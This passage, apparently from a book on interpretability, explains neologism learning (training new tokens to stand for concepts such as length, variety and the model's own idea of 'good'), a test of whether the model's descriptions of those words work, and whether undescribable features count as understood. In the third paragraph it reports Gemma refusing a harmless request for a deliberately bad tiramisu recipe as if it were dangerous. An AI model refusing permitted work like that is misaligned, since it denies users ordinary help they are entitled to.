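An investigator can describe a tested feature with examples of the inputs that activate it, choosing them as carefully as when checking an automated label. They can also describe the feature by its effects, such as "adding this raises the horse score and doesn't change the car score". This is useful even if nobody can tell what the examples have in common.

A third option is to give the feature a new word that the model can use. Hewitt and colleagues do this by adding a token to a language model's vocabulary and training the token's embedding on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The rest of the model stays frozen, so prompts without the new word get the same responses as before.

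In the first experiment, the new word stood for keeping to a requested length. When the prompt asked in ordinary English, the language model Gemma never met the limits tested, such as 600 to 1,000 words. It met them much more often when the prompt used the new word. The second word stood for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always picked 5 or 7, so its chance of finding a randomly chosen number was only about 20% even after 100 guesses. Guessing uniformly would give a 69% chance after 10 guesses. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

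Both of these words taught the model a human concept, but Hewitt and colleagues trained a third to capture what Gemma rates as good, using the answers it had rated highest and lowest. When asked for a response that was "extremely good" in this sense, Gemma gave answers that it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good". When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, it refused, as if the recipe were dangerous. This fits its ratings, where refusals were often among the lowest, and is a small example of learning about a model from a trained word.

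In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method on seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers. On average, a trained word closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples. They also asked the model what each word meant and tested the answer by putting it into the prompt in place of the word. Long descriptions, which a second model compiled from the replies, closed 83% of the gap on average. But for a word that made the model say "like" very often, the description closed only 32%, while the word itself closed 103%.

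This substitution test suits any feature that affects a language model's output, because it measures whether a description has the same effect as the feature. It can also reveal descriptions that work for reasons people can't see. Gemma generated "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant "one sentence long". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the responses of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

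The hardest concept they tried was "answers that a stronger model finds more probable", which has no obvious everyday description. The trained word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples. But 63% of the answers it produced were also short, so brevity may be part of the word's meaning. Training a word also requires examples that share the feature, so it is a way to name and use a feature that someone has already found.

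### Whether a feature without a description counts as understood

Suppose a latent predicts a model's behaviour, changes it when an investigator intervenes, and passes every control, but no description of it works. One view is that nobody understands the latent yet. Hewitt and colleagues summarise this objection to their own position as "We can't understand what we can't describe." In practical terms, the objection is that prediction and control are known to hold only for the inputs someone has tested. People who know that a classifier uses a source tag can foresee that it will fail on photographs from another website, which they couldn't do if they knew only that latent 4,071 raises the horse score. The synonym "lack" also gives people control without understanding, since they can use it to shorten answers with no idea why it works.

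The opposite view is that understanding often comes before words. The best evidence for this comes from chess. Hewitt and colleagues recount that, in the AlphaZero experiments mentioned earlier, Schut and colleagues developed one process for extracting concepts from the program and another for teaching them to people. Earlier research had found familiar ideas in chess programs, such as king safety, but Schut and colleagues looked for new ones that were general enough to teach. They successfully taught the concepts to all four grandmasters in the study, each of whom had won a world title in classical chess, blitz or women's classical chess. They chose champions because such players were the most likely to grasp the new ideas. Four successes out of four are still compatible with a true success rate of 47% among players of this standard, and we can infer little from them about weaker players.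 But the result does show that top experts can learn concepts that are new to them.

Hewitt and colleagues judge a new word by whether people and the model can use it to communicate something useful. That seems too lenient a standard for understanding, because "lack" would meet it. Requiring a full verbal description seems too strict, since people recognise faces and voices that they can't describe well enough for a stranger to pick out. A fairer test is whether people can learn to predict when the feature will activate. An investigator could show them 50 inputs with the latent's activation marked, then ask which of 20 new inputs will activate it, including some of a kind they haven't seen. If half of the new inputs do activate it, 15 correct answers would be better than guessing at the 5% level. People who pass have learned something about the feature, even if they can't say what it is.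 If nobody can learn to predict it, the latent may still be a good monitor, but it would be hard to claim that anyone understands it.
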